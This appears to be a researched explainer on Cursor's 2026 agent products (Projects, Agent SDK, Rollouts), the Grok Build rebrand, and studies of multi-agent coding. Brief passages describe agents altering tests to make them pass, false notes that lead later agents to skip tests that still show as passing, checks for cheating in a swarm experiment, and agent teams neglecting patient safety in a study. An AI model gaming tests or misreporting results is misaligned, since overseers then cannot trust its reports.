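# Cursor's Projects, Agent SDK, production bots and Firetiger acquisition

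## What Cursor released between August and November 2026

Cursor is a set of AI tools for writing software, made by Anysphere. It includes a code editor, a terminal program, and agents that work on the programmer's own computer or on virtual machines in the cloud. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or the editor itself. Between August and November 2026, Anysphere released several products for the work that comes before and after writing code. One plans and delegates large jobs, while others check changes for security flaws and monitor them once they are live. The company also acquired Firetiger, a young firm whose agents monitor running software. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere during the same period, and on 30 November it renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The launch posts all predate the new name, so the products are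 still easier to follow under the old one.

### The company and its plan

Four MIT classmates, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded Anysphere in 2022, according to Contrary Research. They built Cursor on a modified copy of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Truell told Anthropic, whose models Cursor offers, that work on Cursor began at the end of 2022. In December 2025, Fortune reported that Anysphere had 300 employees, $1 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $29.3 billion.

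Cursor's sale to SpaceX grew out of a model-training partnership that the two companies announced in April 2026. Cursor (2026) confirmed on 14 August that the purchase was complete. SpaceX paid in its own shares, at an implied valuation of $60 billion, about twice the previous year's figure, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). Cursor said the deal would give it more computing power, and with it stronger models that cost less to run. Most of what the company released that autumn, though, concerns how work is organised around the models.

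Truell (2026) described the plan for that part before the sale, in a February essay called *The third era of AI software development*. The essay divided the history of AI coding tools into three periods. In the first, an autocomplete feature called Tab guessed the next few lines as the programmer typed. In the second, the programmer gave an agent an instruction, waited, looked at the result and gave another. In the third, which Truell thought was just beginning, many agents run at once for hours on their own cloud machines and return with logs, video recordings and live previews for a person to judge. He compared this to a factory that developers would build and supervise to make software, writing very little of it themselves.

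Truell reported that Cursor had about two and a half Tab users for every agent user in March 2025, and two agent users for every Tab user by February 2026. He also said that cloud agents created 35% of the changes that Cursor's engineers accepted into the company's code, and he expected such agents to do the vast majority of development work within a year. The user ratios are decent evidence that habits changed. The 35% is harder to interpret because changes vary widely in size and Cursor's own engineers are far from typical users.

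In the essay, Truell also conceded that flaky tests, which sometimes fail for no good reason, become a bigger problem with a fleet of agents. A lone programmer can just run the test again, but with a fleet, he wrote, the same test interrupts every run. If he is right, the hard part is no longer the code but the systems around it. In September, Rustam Lalkaka, a Firetiger co-founder who had joined Cursor, wrote that "Writing code is no longer the slow part" in *Bots for the last mile*, which announced two of the new products. He also repeated the company's phrase for its goal, "self-driving codebases", without defining it. A codebase is all the source code behind a product, so taken literally the phrase would mean software that agents change, check and repair without human control. The autumn products stop short of that.

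### How a change reaches production

Cursor runs a service called Origin that hosts code repositories, which store a project's files and the full history of every edit. Most teams keep their repositories on a hosting service such as GitHub, but according to Cursor's changelog, a cloud agent can now start work with no GitHub account connected and save the result to a new Origin repository. In *Firetiger joins Cursor*, Prades described Origin as a "Git forge" for the age of agents. Git is the standard program for tracking versions of code, and a forge is a site that hosts Git repositories along with tools for discussing and accepting changes.

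Before anyone writes code, somebody has to break the request into parts: a box on the page, a rule for computing the new price, and a list of valid codes with their expiry dates. In a Project, Cursor's workspace for a long piece of work, an agent called the coordinator does this. It plans and delegates but writes no code itself. Instead, it starts other agents, called subagents, to write the code. A Project may be overkill for a discount box, since one ordinary agent can manage a small feature. Cursor recommends Projects for work that will outlast a single chat.

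People and agents normally write code on a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. When the branch is ready, its author opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to add the change to the main version. The PR shows the diff, the exact lines the change adds and removes.

Several things then happen more or less at once. Colleagues review the change, which means that they read the diff, comment on it, and approve it or ask for more work. Continuous integration (CI), an automatic system, builds the software and runs its tests. Cursor has three bots for this moment (the company uses "bot" and "agent" almost interchangeably):

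- Bugbot, the oldest of them, reviews code for bugs, style and quality.
- Security Reviewer looks for flaws that an attacker could exploit. In the shop's case it would check, for instance, whether text typed into the discount box could reach the database as a command.
- Rollouts writes a monitoring plan, a comment on the pull request that lists what could go wrong, what effect the change should have, and which measurements would show either one.

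If the tests fail, a coordinator that is following the pull request can send an agent to fix them.

The next step is the merge, when the change joins the main version of the code. A person usually decides whether to merge, but a team can hand part of that decision to an agent built with the Agent SDK, a framework Cursor sells for defining agents in code and deploying them. In *Introducing the Agent SDK*, Lalkaka gives the example of an agent that assesses how risky a pull request is, routes it to the right reviewers, and approves it if it meets the team's written policy. A team could also use the SDK to build an agent for almost any other step.

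The team then deploys the new version, installing it on the servers that run the shop. It often goes first to staging, a test copy that customers never see, then to production, the live system. A cautious team uses a progressive rollout, which sends the new version a small share of traffic at first and more as the team gains confidence, so that a bad change affects few people before someone stops it. Rollouts connects to the team's existing deployment system rather than replacing it, and waits for a notification that a particular change has been deployed.

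The last step is monitoring. Running software emits telemetry, which includes logs of individual events, traces that follow one request through the system, and metrics such as error rates. Rollouts compares telemetry from after the deploy with a baseline from before it to look for regressions, meaning things that work worse after the change than they did before. It gives separate verdicts for staging and production, either of which can be "inconclusive". If the discount box has slowed down checkout, Rollouts identifies the change that is the likely cause and notifies its author. Depending on the team's settings, it can also open a pull request that reverses the change or pass the problem to a cloud agent to fix.

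According to the changelog, today it does not merge that reversal, nor does it roll the software back by itself. The process therefore ends as it began, with a pull request waiting for approval, and for now that is roughly as far as Cursor's own bots can run a codebase on their own.

### The releases in order

Cursor filled in this path over three months, and not from beginning to end.

| Date (2026) | Release | Where it acts | Who could use it at launch |
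|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August | Firetiger joins Cursor | After deployment | No new product yet |
| 10 September | Projects | Planning and writing, with follow-up after release | All users, in beta, over a gradual release |
| 23 September | Rollouts | From pull request to production | Teams and Enterprise plans |
| 23 September | Security Reviewer | Pull request | Teams and Enterprise plans |
| 20 October | Agent SDK | Any step | Generally available |
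| 10 November | Projects for several users | Planning and writing | All users, in beta, over a gradual release |

The Firetiger acquisition came first, a day before the SpaceX purchase closed. Maxime Prades announced it for Cursor without naming a price. He explained the deal by saying that the agents that write code were mostly separate from the systems that show whether it works in production, and that an agent should be able to ship a change, see how it behaves and respond. He promised that a product called Change Monitors would follow soon.

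Cursor released Projects four weeks later. *Introducing Projects*, by Robbins and Lindh, refers to Truell's essay and calls the product "the concrete implementation of that vision". Cursor's engineers had by then used it for several months, and the announcement draws on their experience. It describes three kinds of work: building substantial new features, migrating an entire codebase from one framework or styling system to another, and continual upkeep, which the company calls gardening. Migrations are notoriously hard to finish, and Cursor had run some that took a few hundred pull requests. For all three kinds of work, users can set up subscriptions so that the coordinator acts without waiting for instructions, either on a schedule or in response to a Slack message or a pull request event.

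Cursor released Change Monitors on 23 September under the name Rollouts, less than six weeks after Prades had promised them. In the changelog, Cursor describes Rollouts as its version of the Firetiger product, rebuilt on new foundations. It released Security Reviewer, which it also calls Security Review, the same day. These were the only autumn releases that Cursor did not offer to individual subscribers. The restriction makes some sense for Rollouts, which is of little use without a deployment system and a telemetry provider, but less for Security Reviewer, since a person working alone can commit a password to a repository as easily as a team can. For the first ten days, Cursor gave Teams customers enough credit to try Rollouts on roughly 50 changes, and Enterprise customers enough for about 500.

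On 20 October Cursor released the Agent SDK, which gives developers the framework Cursor had used to build Bugbot, Security Reviewer and Rollouts. In its changelog a month earlier, Cursor had said that Rollouts was built with the "Bot Development Kit", which is very probably the same framework under an earlier name. A team that finds that Security Reviewer flags too much, or misses violations of the team's own rules, can build a replacement with the same tools and run it on Cursor's infrastructure or its own servers.

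The last release, in November, opened Projects to more than one person. Khandelwal announced in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* that users could invite colleagues to a Project. Each person has a private chat with a coordinator, and everyone shares documents and a task board. Projects had begun two months earlier as a tool for getting code written, but several teams at Cursor were already using shared Projects to run their on-call rotations, which determine whose turn it is to deal with faults in production.

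Cursor also made smaller releases that let customers run cloud agents on machines they manage themselves and use a phone to follow and direct agents running on their own computers.

### Cursor becomes Grok Build

SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXSI, put its coding products under one name on Monday 30 November. The Cursor app became Grok Build. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX's existing terminal tool also took that name, and that it looks the same but now uses Cursor's software to coordinate agents. Origin is now Grok Origin, according to Head Topics' *SpaceX傘下、AIコードエディタ「Cursor」を「Grok Build」に名称変更*.

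Teams that had already set up the autumn's products have little to change immediately. From 7 December, anyone who summons an agent from Slack, GitHub or a similar service has to write @Build instead of @Cursor, but existing command-line and API automations still work. Shared Projects and the SDK both carry over, and ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) lists them among Grok Build's new features. The window in which users manage their agents is a complete rewrite, in open beta. SpaceX says a small group of engineers, designers and product managers used Projects to finish that rewrite in weeks, when they had expected it to take months. SpaceX sells the product, however, and the only basis for comparison is the group's own first estimate.

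The choice of models is less settled. Cursor has always let users pick models from competing companies, and Truell, now a senior vice president at SpaceXSI, said it was "continuing to double down" on that. But OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. OpenAI granted a temporary extension that day and, Engadget reported, has not said when it will end. Cursor still offers models from Anthropic and Google, as well as some open-weight models. A team that has tuned its agents' instructions for an OpenAI model may have to redo that work, possibly at short notice.

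## Giving a large piece of work to a Project

### Chat, Automation or Project

A Project is for work that takes many pull requests or goes on for weeks, where later steps depend on what agents learned in earlier ones. It takes some effort to set up and supervise, and Cursor has two lighter options. An ordinary chat with one agent suits a task that a person can describe in a message and check in one sitting, such as fixing a bug with a known cause. An Automation, which Cursor launched in March 2026, starts an agent whenever a trigger fires, such as someone opening a pull request.

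A single chat is usually enough for a feature of two or three pull requests. Cursor's *What is multi-agent coding?* explains that the agent in a chat can start subagents, each with its own context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). The /multitask command runs several requests in parallel, and the Build in Parallel button does the same for the independent steps of a plan while keeping the dependent ones in order. The /autopilot command has a cloud subagent handle a pull request's review comments, conflicts and failing checks, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs*, a log of changes to Cursor's documentation.

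It works less well when the job consists of many separate pull requests. In *Long-Running Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user described trying to have one agent manage 18 independent tasks, each with its own branch and pull request. None finished, and the user had to open a new chat for each task manually. Someone replied that subagents are meant for delegation inside a single session, and recommended separate Cloud Agents. A Project adds a coordinator to manage those Cloud Agents, which is roughly what the user wanted.

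An Automation and a Project can both react to a new pull request, so the choice between them depends mostly on whether the job requires memory. Bugbot, which Cursor's documentation has listed on the Automations page since August, can look for bugs in one pull request without information about earlier ones. But an agent that should act the second time it sees a mistake needs a record of the first time, so that job belongs in a Project.

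Anthropic is rolling out a very similar feature for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude's projects used to be folders of files and chats. In the new version, announced in Anthropic's *Projects redesigned*, a project is one conversation, and Claude splits the work into parallel threads that run in the cloud. According to Anthropic's *What are projects?*, every thread starts with the project's files, repositories, instructions and memory, and Claude reports what is finished and what is waiting for the user. *Claude Code*, on the German site ifun.de, adds that each thread works on its own copy and branch of the repository, so someone still has to resolve conflicts between overlapping edits when merging. At launch the threads ran only on Anthropic's servers, while Cursor's Projects could start local agents from the first day. AlphaSignal's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Code Projects to Run Parallel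 AI Workers Hands-Free* mentions that Anthropic has since added threads with access to the user's computer. The bigger difference for now is that Anthropic is still admitting individual subscribers in stages, with Team and Enterprise customers to follow.

### From a goal to finished work

A user starts a Project from Cursor's left-hand menu and describes the goal to the coordinator. The coordinator passes that description to agents that have never talked to the user, so they won't have any details the user leaves out. Given only "Modernise the wishlist", they would have to guess nearly everything. A better description might specify that signed-in customers can save items and find them again on another device, that nobody may change the database tables behind the basket, and that agents must ask before adding a new software library. The agents can test the first requirement, and the other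 two tell them which decisions they can't make themselves.

For a feature, the coordinator usually starts by sending agents to study the existing system and write down their findings. It then makes a plan and sends other agents to build and test its parts in parallel. The launch post by Robbins and Lindh describes no approval step between planning and building, so a user who wants to approve the plan should ask for that in the first message. The research notes are worth reading before the plan. If a note wrongly lists only one service that reads an item's price, the plan can look sensible and still leave out half the work.

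The coordinator can answer questions and take new directions while its subagents work. When they finish, it brings the work back to the user to check, according to Cursor's changelog. Cloud Agents can attach screenshots, videos and logs to a pull request. The user can also take control of an agent's remote desktop, try the feature there, and hand control back. A video is good evidence that the feature ran at least once, but it shows only the path the agent chose.

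### The cloud machine

Cursor added documentation for Projects on 16 September, six days after the launch. A Project runs on Cloud Agents by default, according to Tech Dev Notes, so the rules for Cloud Agents largely determine what its subagents can do. Each subagent works in an isolated virtual machine that holds a copy of the repository, the libraries the code needs, and any passwords the user has supplied. It makes its changes on a separate branch and pushes them back for review, according to Cursor's *Cloud Agents*. The subagents keep working when the user closes their laptop, and a Project can run more of them at once than a laptop could. Cloud Agents require a paid plan, so although Cursor offered the Projects beta to "all users", some of them probably can't use it.

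Cursor calls setting up this environment the most important step in making cloud agents effective. An agent can do the setup itself, or the user can supply a saved snapshot of a working machine or a Dockerfile, a text file with instructions for building one. If the environment is broken, a Project may return thirty pieces of untested code instead of the one that a single agent would return. A simple precaution is to start one ordinary Cloud Agent first and ask it to run the full test suite and open the application in a browser. If the agent fails because a password is missing, the user has to add the password and start a new agent, since agents already running don't receive it.

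When a test can't run in the cloud, for example because the software has to communicate with a device on the user's desk, the coordinator starts an agent on the user's computer. Some people would prefer a coordinator that uses local agents by default, and a thread on Cursor's forum asking for one had nine replies by late September.

Work that spans several repositories needs an early trial too. Cloud Agents can change more than one repository in one task, but according to Cursor's documentation in mid-August, its long-running agents couldn't yet.

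### Shared context

An agent normally starts a task with only the code and its instructions. A Project adds shared context, a set of files that Cursor keeps in sync across every machine its agents use. The agents save their research there, along with what they learn about the codebase and the user's preferences. If one agent works out how to start a service for testing, it can write down the steps for the next agent to follow.

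Cursor says this makes the coordinator more effective over time, which is plausible as long as the notes are right. Code goes through tests and review before it joins the main version, but the launch post doesn't describe a similar check for notes. An agent can record a guess in the same confident tone as a fact it has tested. Users can reduce this risk by telling the coordinator to make sure every note includes a date and its basis, such as the command an agent ran or the person who made the decision. It also helps to read the files every week or so and delete notes freely.

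Long files cause trouble too, because everything an agent reads takes up room in its context window. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a remedy that Cursor's researchers tried when they had a large group of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. The agents kept useful findings in a folder with a fixed line limit, and every new agent received the folder's contents at the start. The limit forces agents to remove old findings to make room for new ones. The experiment tested the whole system, so we can't tell how much the limit helped, but copying the idea into a Project takes only one sentence of instructions.

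### Subscriptions

Subscriptions let the coordinator act without a new message from the user, who sets them up in plain language, for instance by asking the agent to open a pull request and keep its tests passing. The agent then ends its turn, and Cursor wakes it when a matching event arrives. The event appears as a new message in the same conversation, so the agent still has everything that came before. Cursor's *Capabilities*, which documents the feature for Cloud Agents in general, lists four sources:

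- GitHub can report comments, reviews and other activity on one pull request, on a whole repository, or on all of one author's pull requests. It can also report test results.
- Slack can report replies in a thread, messages in a channel, and new public channels.
- Linear, a tool for tracking tasks and bugs, can report new issues, changes in their status, and comments.
- A timer can wake the agent once after a delay or on a repeating schedule.

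If several events arrive close together, Cursor may wake the agent only once, and the agent rereads the pull request, thread or issue before it acts. This prevents five quick comments from starting five rounds of work. For test results, the agent can wait until every check on a commit has finished and then get one report listing the failures. A single pending check can hold up that report.

A subscription lasts at most 180 days. That is long enough for a feature, but a Project for permanent upkeep needs one for longer, so someone has to renew the subscription about twice a year.

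Cloud Agents on Teams plans also try to fix failing tests automatically in pull requests they created, if the tests run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's testing service. They stop after ten attempts on a pull request. They don't try to fix a failure if the same check was already failing before the change, or if a person has since pushed a commit to the branch or sent the agent another message.

### How Cursor's engineers use Projects

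Most of Cursor's engineers create a Project for each substantial feature, according to Robbins and Lindh. When the feature is ready to try, the coordinator can start an agent that runs it on the engineer's own computer. After release, the same Project can monitor logs and handle bug reports, and it has a record of why the agents built the feature as they did. That record might be the best reason to use a Project for a feature, since the person fixing a bug six weeks later rarely remembers why it was built that way.

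In a migration, the engineer and the coordinator agree on a safe approach, and the coordinator applies it piece by piece. The engineer reviews each pull request closely at first, then less closely as the fixes hold up.

The most detailed example in the launch post is a Project that maintains Cursor's design system, the shared set of buttons, menus and other components that a company uses to build its screens. At first the engineer in charge reviewed every fix and corrected the wrong ones. Now the coordinator scans each new pull request and moves components into the design system where they belong. When it sees the same mistake twice, it adds a lint rule, which is an automatic check for that mistake. This is clever because ordinary software then catches every repeat at almost no cost, and an agent no longer has to notice it.

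Cursor said this Project was "on track to touch 20 to 100 PRs a day", which was a forecast. "Touch" could include scanning a colleague's pull request without changing it. Reviewing 100 pull requests at five minutes each would take more than eight hours a day. The engineer instead checks in where the work needs attention, so the results depend on how well the coordinator picks those places. Cursor gave no figures for how often the coordinator misses a place that needs attention.

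### A migration of 300 pull requests

Suppose an online shop wants to replace its website's old styling system, which it expects to take about 300 pull requests. The launch post describes the general approach but gives no numbers, so the numbers below are a reasonable starting point for a team to adjust.

The shop begins with a pilot of ten pull requests. The engineer in charge picks them by hand and includes awkward cases, such as the checkout, a menu that appears on every page, and an old page that nobody has maintained for years. Easy pages would teach the team very little. The engineer reads every line and compares each page before and after the change.

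The engineer and the coordinator then write down the method and save it in shared context. It should be short enough that every agent can read all of it:

- Each pull request moves one component or page, and changes nothing about how it behaves.
- The agent attaches screenshots from before and after, at phone and desktop widths.
- If the new system has no equivalent for an old style, the agent adds the case to a list and moves on to another page.
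- If the tests still fail after two attempts at a fix, the agent stops and asks.
- One pull request from the pilot serves as the model to copy.

The limit of two attempts is stricter than Cursor's limit of ten. An agent that needs ten attempts to make a restyled page pass its tests has probably found a case that the method doesn't cover, and it may end up changing the tests.

The engineer reads every pull request until 30 in a row have needed no correction. If agents were getting one in ten wrong, a given run of 30 would be clean only about 4% of the time (0.9^30), so a clean run makes an error rate that high unlikely. A rate of one in twenty is harder to rule out, since about a fifth of such runs would be clean. At that rate, if the first 30 pull requests after the pilot were all clean, the remaining 260 would still contain about 13 bad ones.

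For this reason the engineer should review less at this point, but not stop. One option is to read a random fifth of the pull requests, about 52, plus every one that affects the checkout or a component that many pages use. If the same mistake occurs in ten of the remaining pull requests, the random sample has roughly a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If it occurs in three, the chance is only about half. The checkout gets a full review because the sample can miss a rare mistake, and even one mistake there is expensive.

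These calculations assume that mistakes in different pull requests are independent, which is slightly optimistic. All the agents follow the same method, so their mistakes tend to cluster in one kind of page. When the coordinator reaches a new kind, such as the emails the shop sends to customers, the engineer should go back to reading every pull request for a while.

The team also needs to decide in advance when to stop. For example, the coordinator stops opening pull requests if a fault from the migration reaches customers, the engineer has to make the same correction twice within ten pull requests, or more than 15 pull requests are waiting for review. After a fault, the engineer corrects the method and then has agents search everything already merged for the same mistake, a step people tend to forget. The limit on waiting pull requests is there because branches left open for long drift from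 the main version, and agents then spend their time resolving conflicts.

Finally, the shop should define the migration as complete when agents have deleted the old system, the list of odd cases is empty, and a lint rule blocks the old styles. It helps to add that rule early, or to have the coordinator follow new pull requests, because colleagues will otherwise keep writing pages in the old style while agents convert the rest.

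### How a Project goes wrong

A false note in shared context is probably the most troublesome failure, because it spreads. Suppose an agent records that a slow group of tests is broken and safe to skip, when the tests failed that day because of a network fault. Later agents skip them too, and the tests still appear as passing in every report. A user may notice the problem when the same odd choice appears in otherwise unrelated pull requests. Correcting one of those pull requests won't stop the choice from recurring, so the user has to find and fix the note, then check the work that agents did after it appeared.

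A plan can also go out of date within weeks if a colleague renames a service or the company drops a feature. Signs of this include more merge conflicts, or a pull request that restores something a person deliberately removed. A weekly timer can prompt the coordinator to compare the plan with the current code. In the SQLite experiment, Cursor also had agents record decisions in shared design documents. Code that depended on a decision included a link to its document, and the compiler checked the link. Most teams won't build a system like this, but they can easily name the relevant decision in each pull request.

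Subscriptions can trigger work too often. Cursor's changelog suggests pointing a Project at a Slack channel for bug reports, where the coordinator starts delegating each time a bug comes in. Such channels also contain duplicates, questions and complaints about intended behavior. If the coordinator treats them all as bugs, it will open pull requests that nobody asked for, often several for one bug, and the user's bill will grow. Cursor merges events that arrive in a burst, but this doesn't help when two people report the same bug on different days. It is safer to have the coordinator first reply with a description of the suspected bug, and start work only after a person agrees.

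The opposite problem, a stalled Project, is harder to notice because it looks just like a Project with nothing to do. This can happen when a subscription has expired or a check has stayed pending for days. Runs also continue when a connected service rejects an agent's login. Cursor skips that service's tools and records the error on the run's dashboard. A short weekly report on what the Project received and did would reveal most of these problems, as long as someone checks that the report arrives.

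The software that shares a Project's context can also fail. Tilipman (2026) reported in *Projects Context Bug* that the program connecting a self-hosted machine to Cursor had updated itself and begun saving the index of a Project's files in a format the desktop app couldn't read. The app displayed "Couldn't sync project content", and restarting it didn't help. Resetting the index fixed the problem, but it returned within about six minutes of the updated program reconnecting. Tilipman eventually got both the app and the self-hosted machine working by manually running the previous version of the program. This is one user's report, though a careful one, and it concerns machines that customers manage themselves. A team that depends on a Project's notes should still keep a copy of the important ones, such as the migration method, in the code repository, which records every change.

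## Dividing the work among agents and teammates

### Why the planner writes no code

A Project's coordinator delegates every change, even a single line. Cursor designed it this way mostly because of the limits of an agent's memory, as Wilson Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. A large job has the shape of a tree, in which a goal divides into parts, and those parts divide again until each piece is small enough to code. An agent that does the whole job alone has to keep the goal, its place in the tree and the details of the current piece in its context window at once, and over a long run it tends to lose either the goal or the details. If one agent only plans, its context never fills up with error messages and half-finished functions, and the agents that write the code only have to keep track of their own piece. Lin suspects that this separation matters more than the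 speed of working in parallel.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested part of this idea in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They took programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours, by which time it was making little progress, and continued the work in two ways. One agent resumed the old conversation, while another started with an empty conversation and cleared it every three hours. The agent that started with an empty conversation was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons (three programs with two models), although the final scores were close in five of them. A new team of agents starting from the same code did no better than the single agent with the fresh start for the same money.

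So a small context seems to help, but a user can get much of that benefit by opening a new chat. On randomly chosen tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that letting an agent delegate raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at roughly three to four times the cost. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points, so nobody would notice a gain that small on one task.

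Delegation helped more on hard tasks. On sixteen of them, it added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because a single agent stopped checking its work too early. One extra sentence telling the single agent to study the original program's behaviour before copying it recovered 6.7 of those points. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, delegation added only 2.8 points. The main agent in these tests could also write code, so they didn't measure how one that only planned would have done. The results still suggest trying one agent and a fresh chat before setting up a Project for a job that would take an afternoon or less.

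### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

Cursor's most detailed test of planners and workers is its attempt to rebuild SQLite. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) reports that Lin published the results on 20 July. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a web browser, in which Cursor used planners, sub-planners and workers, with a judge to decide when they were done. Lin admits that the browser fell far short of polished software.

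Cursor gave a swarm, a large group of agents, the 835-page SQLite manual and told it to build the whole database in Rust. The agents had no internet access and no copy of SQLite, its source code or its tests. Lin ran an old and a new version of the swarm software with the same models and amount of time. He graded both with sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project that contains millions of queries with known answers. The agents did not know the suite existed, and Cursor's researchers reviewed the code afterwards for cheating and shortcuts.

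After four hours, the new swarm's databases answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models. The old swarm's scored between 11% and 77%. All four combinations of models eventually reached 100% with the new swarm, at very different prices. The Decoder read these totals from Cursor's charts:

| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
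| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers use most of the tokens, so their price largely determines the bill. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while the Composer workers under Opus cost $411. Lin says a few decisions need a strong model, and a cheaper one can then follow detailed instructions. The quality of those instructions still matters. Fable 5 spent slightly less on planning than Opus, but its workers then used several times as many tokens.

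Cheaper subagents don't always save money. When Lyu and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, the system cost more than Sol working alone and scored about two points lower.

The swarm software made the biggest difference with Grok 4.5. The old version saved 68,000 changes in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines, before Lin paused it. The new version saved changes at about a seventieth of that pace and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. With Fable 5 planning, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one 9,908. The shorter code may be the most useful result for an ordinary team, which has to maintain it afterwards.

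The experiment compares swarms with each other, so it can't show that a swarm beats a single agent. Lin also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which apparently means using one model for both roles, but he graded those runs only informally. He dropped GPT-5.6 Sol from the test because it went into runaway spirals and he had no time to adjust the prompts. Anyone who changes the model behind a working Project should probably watch the Project closely at first.

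A bigger problem is that SQLite is an unusually convenient target. Its manual describes a finished product in great detail, and the requirements didn't change during the work. The models had almost certainly seen SQLite's public source code in training, so withholding it from the agents had a limited effect. A team adding a wishlist to its shop might start with a page of notes, which will change once people try the first version. The team also has to write its own tests, because it has no suite of millions of correct answers. Even sqllogictest checks only the answers to queries, so a database could pass all of it and still be slow or lose data in a power cut.

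### When agents get in each other's way

Some work is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, found that every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks. The tasks came from the game Minecraft, where each object a player makes uses up materials that later steps need, as The Decoder explains in *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. On financial analysis, where agents could study sales and costs separately, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. The models are now a year old and the exact percentages have probably changed, but it is still useful to check a plan for steps that depend on each other. If the wishlist page and its reminder emails both rely on a new database table, one agent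 should finish the table and get it merged before the coordinator starts the others.

Agents can also build the same thing twice, which Lin calls "split-brain design". In the old Grok run, planners that were unaware of each other created 54 packages of code, including three for SQL, the database query language. The new run produced nine. Lin fixed the problem by telling planners to make design decisions themselves instead of passing them down, and by forbidding any two branches of the tree from deciding the same question. A user can give a Project's coordinator the same rule.

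This rule matters more for agents than for people, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices at the same time. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branches the same name.

Planners that do know about each other may repeatedly undo each other's changes. Cursor addresses this with the design documents described earlier, which have links that the compiler checks. When two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them, and the links carry the decision to all the code that depends on it. Two smaller fixes deal with the files where agents collide most. A worker can flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up. An agent may also deliberately break core code if it leaves a comment explaining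 why, so that other agents can adapt their work when that work stops compiling.

Cursor gives the remaining conflicts to a neutral agent, which has no work of its own to defend. Lin found that workers were bad at resolving conflicts themselves, and either overwrote the other change or gave up their own. But the neutral agent may come in too late. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two requests for the same code that clashed unless someone designed a joint solution. When two Opus 4.8 agents worked separately and Git merged the results, both requests worked in 14% of cases. Adding a model trained to resolve conflicts raised this to 16%. Across six setups based on open-weight models, it raised the average from 9% to 19%. Cursor's agent may well be better than this off-the-shelf model, but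 if both agents wrote their code assuming that nothing else was changing, the right design may not exist in either version.

A coordinator can avoid much of this because it reads all the requests first. Mediratta and colleagues also gave both requests to one Opus agent that had to delegate them to subagents, as a Project's coordinator does. It succeeded in 58% of the clashing cases, compared with 62% for an agent that did everything itself. Delegating lowered the open-weight models' success rate more, from 60% to 46%.

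### Making one agent responsible for the whole

Even if all the pieces fit together, the result can be bad in a way that no single worker was responsible for noticing. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using a team that closely resembles a Project. A manager agent, which could read the code but not change it, divided the job into eight parts and gave each one to a coding agent. The coding agents couldn't message each other.

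The agents' main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals so they could measure which one the agents gave up. They ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

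With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17. A stronger model therefore won't necessarily fix the problem, and a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

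The researchers attribute the teams' lower scores to diffusion of responsibility, as when every bystander at an accident expects someone else to call an ambulance. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, sometimes because the fault lay in another agent's part. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to 4 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence is weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

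The researchers tried having coding agents review each other, having separate reviewers, and having the manager review everything. None of these worked reliably, and reviewers failed to close the gap even when told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models.

The best remedy was for the manager to write a document stating what the whole system had to achieve, then make one coding agent responsible for safety, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the recommender, teams came within a few points of a single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The document alone helped only a little. It seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts of the system, but it didn't make them test more.

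Unlike these teams, a Project has an important safeguard in a user who can answer questions. A coordinator could report that the two goals are incompatible and ask which matters more. The sepsis task also forces a failure, which most software tasks don't, and all the models came from Anthropic, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to how a wishlist would turn out. But the division of labour is nearly the same, and an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found the same general pattern across 12 tasks.

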